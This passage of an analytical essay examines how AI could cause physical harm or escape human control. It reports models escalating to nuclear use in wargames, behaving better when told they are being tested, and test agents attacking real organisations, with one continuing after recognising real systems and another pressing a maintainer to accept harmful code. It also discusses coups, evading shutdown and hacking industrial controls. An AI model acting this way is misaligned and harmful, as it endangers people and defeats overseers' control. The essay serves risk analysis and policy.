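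Rivera and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. In each game, eight copies of one model led eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and started each game from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and most escalated even from the peaceful start. The models tended to build up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found similar results in 12 newer models.

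The tendency to escalate may be easy to reduce. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful scenario with a small model that had received little safety training. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and the model stopped using nuclear weapons altogether. They concluded that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models in national security work are premature. But a similarly short instruction could presumably make a model more aggressive, so the result is less reassuring about misuse than about accidents.

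Newer models play these games with much more sophistication. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

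At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times, twice because a rule that simulated accidents had replaced a less extreme choice and once because Gemini chose it deliberately.

A model's restraint in one setting was a poor guide to its restraint in another, so an army that tested GPT-5.2 or Claude only in calm conditions would have misjudged it. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its low-level moves, but it usually went further once the conflict became nuclear.

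A larger study seems to contradict Payne's results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 recommendations from eight models, using 151 expert-written scenarios with different countries and wordings. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, although some recommended a nuclear threat in more than a fifth of their answers.

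Part of the difference comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each, counting both players. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47.

So a model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike could still launch one in nearly half of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between the models and from Payne's set-up, in which two rivals provoked each other and one of them had to win. Real crises also involve many decisions, but a government can usually stop without automatically losing.

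Jensen and colleagues also found that the models answered inconsistently. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A commander who asked such a model once would not know whether asking again would produce the opposite advice.

Models' answers also depend on how researchers phrase the question. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike but made the decision when it was presented as a move in an academic game. Such refusals are a weak safeguard against a user who rephrases the request.

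In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (September 2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling them that they were "tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 with it. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and his sentence is more explicit than a real test would be. But a model that recognized an ordinary safety test might also behave better during it than afterwards, which would make the test less reliable.

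These experiments show that current models can plan, bluff and escalate, and that small changes in the set-up can greatly change what they do. The experiments are poor evidence of how often a model would escalate in a real war, because the models chose from fixed lists of options, no lives were at stake, and an army would add its own instructions, data and human staff. Jensen and colleagues also had no human experts' answers for comparison. None of the experiments tested whether a model would use real machines against the people who had put it in command, which is what matters most for loss of human control.

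### Replacing soldiers who could refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that handing weapons to AI could be dangerous even if the AI obeyed perfectly. A coup, like any large campaign of violence, needs people who might refuse to take part, especially soldiers and officials. If AI systems can do their work, a very small group could seize power without them.

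Soldiers have refused such orders many times. In August 1991, members of the Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, commanders did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out of parliament, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law. But refusal works only if enough people refuse. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and sent other units, which killed hundreds of people or more.

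Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state might openly demand military AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company might secretly build a loyalty into its models, which armies would then buy without knowing. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack on a scale nobody else could match. Davidson and his co-authors do not think the whole army would have to be machines, because some past coups succeeded with a few battalions once other units had decided not to fight.

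The argument is mainly about loss of human control rather than mass casualties. Rifles and armoured vehicles have been enough for most coups in history, so a coup could rely entirely on conventional weapons, and the uncertainty is about the software.

An AI-enabled coup is unlikely in the next year or two because armies are nowhere near replacing their soldiers. Drones now do much of the killing in Ukraine, but people still hold ground, guard buildings and make arrests, all of which a coup requires. However, a government might need far fewer machines to hold its own capital than to fight a war, so police drones and armed robots kept at home could matter more for a coup than anything used at the front.

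Another objection is that an AI could refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a person. Soldiers have obeyed many terrible orders out of fear, loyalty or habit, and an AI has no family to threaten. Davidson and his co-authors largely agree, so they want developers and governments to build military systems that follow the law and will not help with a coup. But somebody has to decide what counts as an unlawful order, and a leader who controlled the system's training could change that definition much faster than anyone could retrain a human army.

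Critics also point out that the plotters would still face rival agencies, other countries and a public that could stop working. Rival agencies are probably the most useful of these obstacles in practice. A government could make it harder for any one group to control everything by buying its military AI from several suppliers and putting different people in charge of each system. General strikes would be somewhat less effective in an economy that AI largely ran.

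The plotters would also make themselves vulnerable to the AI. They would have to trust it to seize power for them, and they would have removed the people who might have kept it in check. If it had goals of its own, it would already be in the position most useful to a misaligned AI. A human coup could therefore make an AI takeover much easier.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, and a commander who activates a fully autonomous weapon in a carefully chosen area may have exercised enough judgment.

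The directive relies mainly on review and testing. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Testers must examine each weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it should break off the attack or ask for further instructions.

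Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the special review, and neither do human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. These exceptions make sense for defence against missiles, but the waiver is more worrying because an army is most likely to use it during a war, when it has the least time for testing.

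The directive is also an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. It doesn't seem to prevent AI from initiating actions while humans monitor, as the Pentagon's revised targeting guidance describes. The directive slows the introduction of autonomous weapons and makes specific officials accountable for them, but it doesn't limit how many weapons one AI system may direct.

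### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

For a time, Anthropic's contract terms were stricter than the government's rules. While negotiating a $200 million contract, the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses".

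When the talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a national security "supply-chain risk", a label meant for companies that might expose military systems to sabotage by an enemy. It was the first time the government had publicly applied this label to an American company under the statute, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, saying that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had given it no chance to dispute the decision. The government replied that the problem was the contract terms, not the company's opinions.

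Each side has since won something in court. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and blocked it permanently. Her order still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). But the Pentagon may not tell other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with the company.

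On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a second case, letting the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). PJ Media explains that the California case depended on a statute about hostile or malicious conduct, while the law in the Washington case covers anyone able to deny or disrupt a system's operation. The second law could therefore apply to Anthropic even if it had no bad intentions. Both rulings stood at the end of September, so Anthropic had defeated one designation, but the other still shut it out of military work.

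Each side has a reasonable point. A commander needs to know whether software will work during an operation, and most people would not want a private company to decide which lawful missions an army may carry out. But Anthropic knows more than its customers about how its models fail, and the simulations described above support its doubts about the models' reliability.

The appeals court's reasoning also matters for the argument about coups, because the court accepted that software which might refuse a lawful task is a security risk. Davidson and his co-authors want software that refuses unlawful tasks. An AI could in principle refuse every unlawful task and carry out every lawful one, but a model cautious enough to refuse a doubtful order will sometimes refuse a lawful one by mistake. Suppliers have now seen that such refusals can get their software treated as a security risk, so procurement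 favours systems that obey.

A contract also binds only the company that signs it. If Anthropic refuses and a competitor accepts, the military still gets its autonomous weapon, perhaps with a less reliable model. Only a rule that applied to every supplier, and preferably to rival armies as well, would prevent this.

### The treaty talks of November 2026

Governments came closest to such a rule in Geneva, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended on 21 November 2026. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres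 had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

The final text was weaker than many governments had hoped. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to the Associated Press account in NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The mandate places no new restriction on any weapon.

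More than 100 states wanted a binding treaty. They worry that machines cannot make the judgments that the law of war requires, such as whether an attack would harm too many civilians, and that there may be nobody to hold accountable when a machine makes a mistake. Supporters outside government also fear that delay will normalize the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other campaigning organizations, called for binding rules before armies come to depend on such systems. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, although it uses more military drones than almost any other country.

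The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict all other autonomous weapons. It argues that armies must be able to predict and limit a weapon's effects to protect civilians. It said it "regrets" the outcome and urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 states backed at the UN in October.

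The United States opposed binding rules. American diplomats have argued for years that the law of war already covers these weapons, and that autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more accurate. That is possible in some cases, for example when a missile breaks off an attack after failing to recognize its target. The argument about accuracy is stronger against a complete ban than against rules on how armies use the weapons.

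Russia went further and dragged out the talks to prevent tighter limits, according to a *Guardian* report relayed by LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026). Russia officially holds that existing law is sufficient and that new rules would be premature while states still disagree on definitions. That position has become less convincing since September, when the expert group adopted an agreed characterization by consensus. Russia also has an interest in delay, because it already uses drones that probably choose their own targets.

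Israel has long taken a view close to the American one. It holds that existing law is adequate and that autonomous functions can help an army comply with it. In 2025 it voted with the United States and Russia against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Israel also makes and exports such weapons, and depends on automated air defence.

The convention works by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join. Such a treaty might still make the weapons less respectable and harder to sell, but that effect can be fragile. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in late 2025 and early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

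Compliance would be difficult to verify even if every country signed, because a software update could remove a drone's need for human approval. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no existing method can establish whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Governments could more easily verify limits on hardware, such as the number of armed drones stationed near cities, because inspectors can count drones as they count missiles.

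### Would any of these rules cover an AI acting against its operators?

None of them addresses this case directly. The law of war binds governments, armed groups and individuals. It can hold a commander responsible for deploying a weapon recklessly, but it assumes some person or organization is using the weapon. If an AI turned an army's drones on that army, there would be no enemy government to hold responsible, and punishing the commander afterwards would not stop the drones.

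A treaty like the one the Red Cross proposes would indirectly limit the weapons a misaligned AI could use, because fewer armies would own machines that could attack people without approval. But most proposals focus on weapons that select and attack targets. Such a treaty might not cover a decision-support system that steadily misled the commanders using it, because a human would still approve every strike. Similarly, Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the military from using Claude for analysis or planning.

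Directive 3000.09 comes closest to addressing misaligned AI. It incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. It also calls for cybersecurity and protection against tampering, which matter if an AI tries to gain unauthorised access to weapons. These requirements are less certain to work against a misaligned AI than against a faulty program, particularly if the shutdown order had to pass through a network that the AI was managing.

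Testing has a similar weakness, because the directive assumes that a weapon that behaves properly in realistic tests will behave much the same in the field. Chupilkin's result gives some reason to doubt this for language models, even when the model does not intend to deceive. A stricter rule could require a way to shut down the weapons that does not depend on the AI controlling them, and could limit how many weapons any one system may command. Officials could apply both measures without knowing the AI's goals, and the measures would also make it harder for a small group to use the weapons in a coup.

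## How far an AI could take control of machines by hacking

An AI that nobody had put in charge of weapons could still try to hack other people's machines. To kill people this way, it would have to get into the right network and from there reach the computers that run a physical process. It would then have to make that process dangerous despite the safety systems, while people were close enough to be hurt. In 2026 AI systems became very good at getting into networks. There is much less evidence that they could carry out the later steps, and human attackers have rarely managed them.

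### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their hacking skill on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The network was small and undefended, and the models started with access to it.

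AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design and build, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models also did original security research, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges.

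The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI calls the result a floor, since larger budgets or human help could improve it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organizations on security, does not regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But it thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks by themselves.

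The security firm Irregular also found GPT-6 Astra dangerous to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results may not conflict, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 100 per cent at finding and using software flaws, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At avoiding detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. This weakness would have mattered less in AISI's range than in a well-run company, because the range had no security team to hide from.

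### AI agents inside real organizations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. They also compromised accounts on other online services. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

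Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, which Irregular had supplied, left the connection open. The oldest of the three models recognized that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped on its own, and Anthropic thought even it had gone too far. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

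AISI also had an incident in late July. Its report, quoted in Willison (2026), *Incident Report*, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 test attempts. In one, an agent tried to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept harmful code, and the volunteer refused. AISI knows of no real-world harm.

None of the published accounts reports physical harm from these incidents. The agents attacked computers that store software and data, and no machinery depended on those computers. Under the definitions used here, the incidents fall somewhere between accidents and misalignment. The agents were trying to complete assigned tasks, but in ways their developers had not intended, and in some cases despite signs that the targets were real. An agent that would attack real computers for a test score might also hack into a power station if its task seemed to require it.

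### Reaching industrial controls

AISI has one range with an industrial control system, called "Cooling Tower". It has seven steps, far fewer than the office range, according to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. No model had completed it by April 2026. Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, so its failure was weak evidence of how it would handle the industrial part. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts.

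This is the best public evidence that an AI can get from an office network to simulated industrial controls without help. It is weak evidence about a real plant, because the range had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A simulation also cannot show whether anyone would have been hurt. AISI's success with Zero Energy does not show that an AI could take control of a real plant either, because that range simulates a research company's computers and has no industrial machinery.

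Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested how well ten models could plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in about 90 per cent of attempts, while the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) managed 36 per cent, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Frenos acknowledged that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. It also gave the models information about their targets that a real attacker would have to collect. The results are therefore better evidence of how well models understand industrial systems than of whether they can attack one.

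In the only documented real-world attempt, people attacking a Mexican water utility in January 2026 used Claude, which pointed them to a connection with the utility's industrial network and suggested how to use it, but they did not get through. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) calls this the first documented attempt by AI to reach such systems. Kaspersky's team still found it alarming because it thinks AI may soon supply the expertise that most attackers now lack.

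### Cyberattacks that affected physical equipment

Human attackers have been trying to sabotage machinery for well over a decade. The table gives the best-known cases and several recent ones.

| Attack | Physical effect | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Destroyed roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Probably years of work by American and Israeli agencies |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Months inside three electricity companies |
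| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | Months of preparation and purpose-built software |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | A petrochemical plant shut down safely | Probably years inside the company's networks |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | A valve released extra water for four hours, without damage | Little |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Ruined control equipment, but heat and power continued | Long preparation at the main target |
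| Israeli food plant, 2026 | A refrigeration unit failed and released refrigerant | Considerable knowledge of refrigeration |
| French shops, October 2026 | Spoiled food, damaged refrigeration and at least 15 fires | Little |

No public account attributes a death to any of these attacks. The most ambitious ones needed a government and a lot of time. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges like Iran's, but Iran still replaced the centrifuges it lost fairly quickly.

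The Polish attack shows how much an intruder can damage without achieving the intended effect. In cold, snowy weather, it struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity, and security software at the heating plant blocked the attempt to destroy its data. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, the national team that responds to cyber incidents, compares the attacks to arson. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence.

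The French attack was far cruder but spread much further. IBTimes UK's *France Warns Iran of Possible Undisclosed Response After Supermarket Cyberattack* reports that intruders changed the settings of refrigeration equipment at about 700 sites on the night of 11 October. One supermarket chain put its losses at "tens of millions of euros" in a single day. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. IBTimes UK's *'Unable To Manage Fridges'* reports that Iran denies this and that the European Commission has not independently confirmed it. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* quotes a security engineer as saying that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". If he is right, the attackers did not need AI, and an AI agent could probably have done the same.

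A more dangerous attempt followed in early November. Intruders changed the settings of cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service before staff intervened, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026). No blood was lost. If staff had noticed later, patients might have died because they couldn't get a transfusion, without any machine injuring them directly.

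Indirect deaths of this kind have very probably happened already. In 2024 criminals disabled a company that analysed blood samples for London hospitals, and one hospital trust later said that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. These attackers lock up data for money and don't interfere with any physical process, so an attack can kill people without most of the chain described above. But the numbers are far below mass casualties, and hospitals usually find ways to work on paper.

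### Why so few people died

Dangerous plants usually have safety equipment that works separately from the main controls. Some of it is purely mechanical, such as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, and software cannot hold it shut. The Triton malware is frightening because its makers targeted the computers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. They made a mistake that caused those computers to shut the plant down. A more careful attacker might have disabled them, but would still have had to cause a dangerous fault in the plant and get past any mechanical protection.

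In 1984, gas from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people when several safety systems had failed or were out of service. The accident did not involve hacking, but it shows that some industrial sites could cause mass casualties if enough of their protections failed together. Plant owners should therefore be reluctant to connect all of those protections to one network.

People can also often run machines by hand. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on themselves, which was in some ways easier because the grid was old. This may be harder in countries that have automated more thoroughly, especially if they no longer employ enough people who know how to do it.

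Differences between sites have also protected people. Two chemical plants that make the same product may have different equipment, layouts and safety limits, so an attacker who has studied one still has a lot to learn about the other. This protection was missing in the French attack, where hundreds of shops used similar equipment and one method worked in most of them. The danger to people was fairly low because the shops were closed at night and a refrigerator contains little that can kill people outside the building. Mass-produced equipment in more hazardous places would be a greater worry.

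The death toll may instead be low because the attackers did not want to kill anyone. That is probably true of Stuxnet, and most states have avoided cyberattacks that might start a war. An AI or a terrorist might not be so restrained, in which case the record would understate the danger. But Russia has had little reason for restraint in Ukraine, where its missiles and bombs have killed thousands of civilians. In January 2024 a cyberattack cut off the heating of about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv for almost two days in freezing weather, but it caused no known deaths. Russia's continued reliance on missiles suggests that hacking is a less effective way to kill people than the conventional weapons an army already has.

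An AI's main advantage over these attackers would probably be the number of sites it could attack. If other networks were as easy as Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into 1,000 of them for about $168,000. Suppose, for illustration, that it got into 10,000 industrial sites and one intrusion in a thousand led to a serious accident. The ten resulting accidents might together kill a great many people. But the attempts would not be independent, because operators elsewhere would disconnect their plants after the first few accidents. The AI would have to strike everywhere at nearly the same time, so it would need to stay hidden in thousands of networks while it prepared. Irregular's results suggest that hiding is one of current models' weaker skills.

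### Cars, commercial drones and robots

Cars are the most numerous powerful machines that accept commands over the internet. In 2015 researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. At motorway speed they could stop it accelerating, but they could interfere with the brakes and steering only when it was moving slowly. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2025 researchers from the security company PCAutomotive turned the steering wheel of a moving Nissan Leaf, although they first had to get close to the car.

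Researchers who reached many cars at once have usually had much less control over each one. In 2024 Sam Curry and three colleagues showed that they could locate, unlock and start millions of Kias through the company's online services, but could not steer them. Kia fixed the problem before they published. Nobody has publicly demonstrated control of the steering or brakes of a whole fleet at once.

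Manufacturers have access to whole fleets because they send software updates to their vehicles. Tesla used an update to carry out a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, reported that the Chinese manufacturer of some of its electric buses could in theory stop them remotely, though it could not drive them. An intruder who took over a manufacturer's update system would still have to defeat the checks each vehicle uses to confirm that new software is genuine. These checks are probably the most important barrier to expanding an attack from one car to a million.

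Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, warned in *Kill Switch* (2019) that an attack on a whole fleet of cars at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people. The estimate assumes that the attacker already controls the fleet. Private cars are parked about 95 per cent of the time, so of a million hacked cars, only around 50,000 would be on the road at an average moment. Many of those would be moving slowly, and drivers could often still brake. A larger share of robotaxis would be on the road, with no driver to brake, but there are far fewer robotaxis than private cars.

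Commercial drones are less promising targets. *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller et al., 2023) reports 16 security flaws in drones made by DJI, the largest manufacturer. Some let an attacker crash a drone in flight, and DJI fixed them before the paper appeared. A falling camera drone can injure someone, but it carries no weapon. Most drones are also packed away with a flat or disconnected battery at any given time, so an intruder could not simply launch a fleet of them.

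In 2025 two researchers showed that they could take over several models of walking robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, and that one infected robot could infect others nearby. In early 2026 a hobbyist trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum cleaner found that he could also access about 7,000 others in people's homes. Neither kind of machine is well suited to killing, though a vacuum cleaner can spy on its owner and a small walking robot can knock someone over. Factory robots are much stronger, but they are usually bolted down behind barriers, with an emergency stop that people can press. The danger would grow if large numbers of strong, mobile robots came to depend on one manufacturer's servers.

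### Can an outsider seize an autonomous weapon?

Armed drones would be useful to an AI that wanted to cause physical harm. Outsiders have interfered with military drones several times, but have seldom gained control of them. Iraqi militants watched video from American drones in 2009. In 2011 Iran captured an American surveillance drone and said that it had taken control of it, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Ukraine has sent many Russian long-range drones off course with false navigation signals. These signals can make a drone miss its target, but they do not let Ukraine direct it to a new one.

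An outsider who broke into an FPV drone's radio link might be able to steer the drone. But the intruder would need to be within radio range, would have only minutes to act, and would have to repeat the work for each drone. The pilot would notice quickly, too. Seizing thousands of drones in flight would therefore be extremely difficult.

Fully autonomous drones are even harder to hijack in flight because they need no radio link, which leaves an outsider almost nothing to take over. A country worried only about this kind of hijacking should therefore prefer them.

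Autonomy protects a drone from outsiders in flight, but an intruder can still act before launch. An army will usually install the same software on thousands of drones, so someone who altered that software, or the list of objects it attacks, could change what the whole fleet does. This would be less useful with piloted drones, because a pilot who saw the drone heading for the wrong target could often steer it away. A fully autonomous drone has no pilot to correct it, and its owners may have no means of calling it back, which makes its software a more valuable target.

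The balance between these effects depends on how an army updates its software. Outsiders would find it difficult to corrupt drones that receive new software only from a device kept off every network, though an insider could still do it. Updating over a network would leave drones much more exposed, but armies at war tend to do this because they need to change their software often, sometimes every few weeks, to keep up with the enemy.

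Limiting a drone's communication link could restore some protection. The drone could be built to accept only one authenticated command, an order to abandon its attack. An outsider who stole that command could stop the drone but not redirect it. An enemy might jam the command, so the drone should also give up automatically after a set time or outside a set area. Neither measure helps if the intruder has already rewritten the software that carries it out, so the cut-off would have to be in separate hardware, like the independent safety equipment in a chemical plant.

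If an army used an AI only to maintain its drones' software, the AI would already have legitimate access and would not need to hack anything. Its changes would look like ordinary work.

### Defenders' use of AI, and what would change the assessment

At present, an AI that could break into many networks would probably find it much easier to steal money, disable computers or interrupt services than to kill thousands of people through hacked machinery. The most useful evidence would come from testing models against a skilled security team trying to stop them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that tests should include active defenders. If the models succeeded, this would greatly weaken the argument that their poor evasion limits the danger. A test on a realistic plant, with its independent safety equipment in place, would provide even better evidence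 about physical harm. If models regularly got past that equipment, mass casualties from hacking would look considerably more likely.

More people will soon have access to these abilities. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027, since such models now lag the leading ones by four to six months. AISI put the gap at six to ten months in 2025. Companies can refuse dangerous requests to the models they run themselves. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and refusing users' requests would not restrain a misaligned AI that acted without being asked.

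Defenders can use the same models. When AISI tried this on its own systems, several models found critical flaws that nobody had noticed, and AISI fixed them. A company could also pay a few hundred dollars for a simulated attack on its network and repeat it every week. Defenders have some advantages over attackers, because they can inspect their own software, monitor everything on the network and disconnect parts of it.

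These advantages are smaller in industry, where finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. Researchers had reported weaknesses in the French refrigeration equipment before the attack, and the manufacturer had issued fixes for newer versions. Much of the equipment was too old to receive them, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. Other machines need a technician to update each one in person, or cannot stop running long enough to be updated. The NCSC now advises organizations to fix flaws within hours, which is realistic for an office computer but rarely for a power station.

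AI will therefore probably help the defenders of modern office networks more than the owners of old machinery. Those owners would gain more from simple measures, such as taking equipment off the internet and keeping staff who can operate it by hand. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) found that trivial security failings cause most cyberattacks on important production equipment, so these measures would prevent many attacks whether or not an AI was behind them.

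Defensive AI also carries a risk. To repair a network within hours, it may need permission to change almost anything on it, and a misaligned AI with that permission would not have to break in. Operators of dangerous plants could let a defensive AI look for flaws and isolate infected computers without giving it access to the physical controls or safety equipment. Repairs to those systems would be slower, because an engineer would have to approve and install them.

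## An AI's need for people, robots and working industry

An AI that had hacked into an army's drone depot would still need people to charge the drones, load them and drive them to within range of a target. It would also depend on the people who mine the metals, build the motors and repair the lorries. Every conventional scenario needs some of this labour, ranging from a small amount for a single attack with weapons already in place to a working economy for a campaign that lasts for months.

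The AI's own computers need labour too, because they depend on electricity, cooling and spare parts. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 AI chips in 2024, unexpected faults, mostly in hardware, interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but somebody eventually has to replace the broken parts, and making new ones is much harder. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, employs more than 80,000 people and buys its most advanced machines from a Dutch company with about 5,000 suppliers.

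### Hiring and deceiving people

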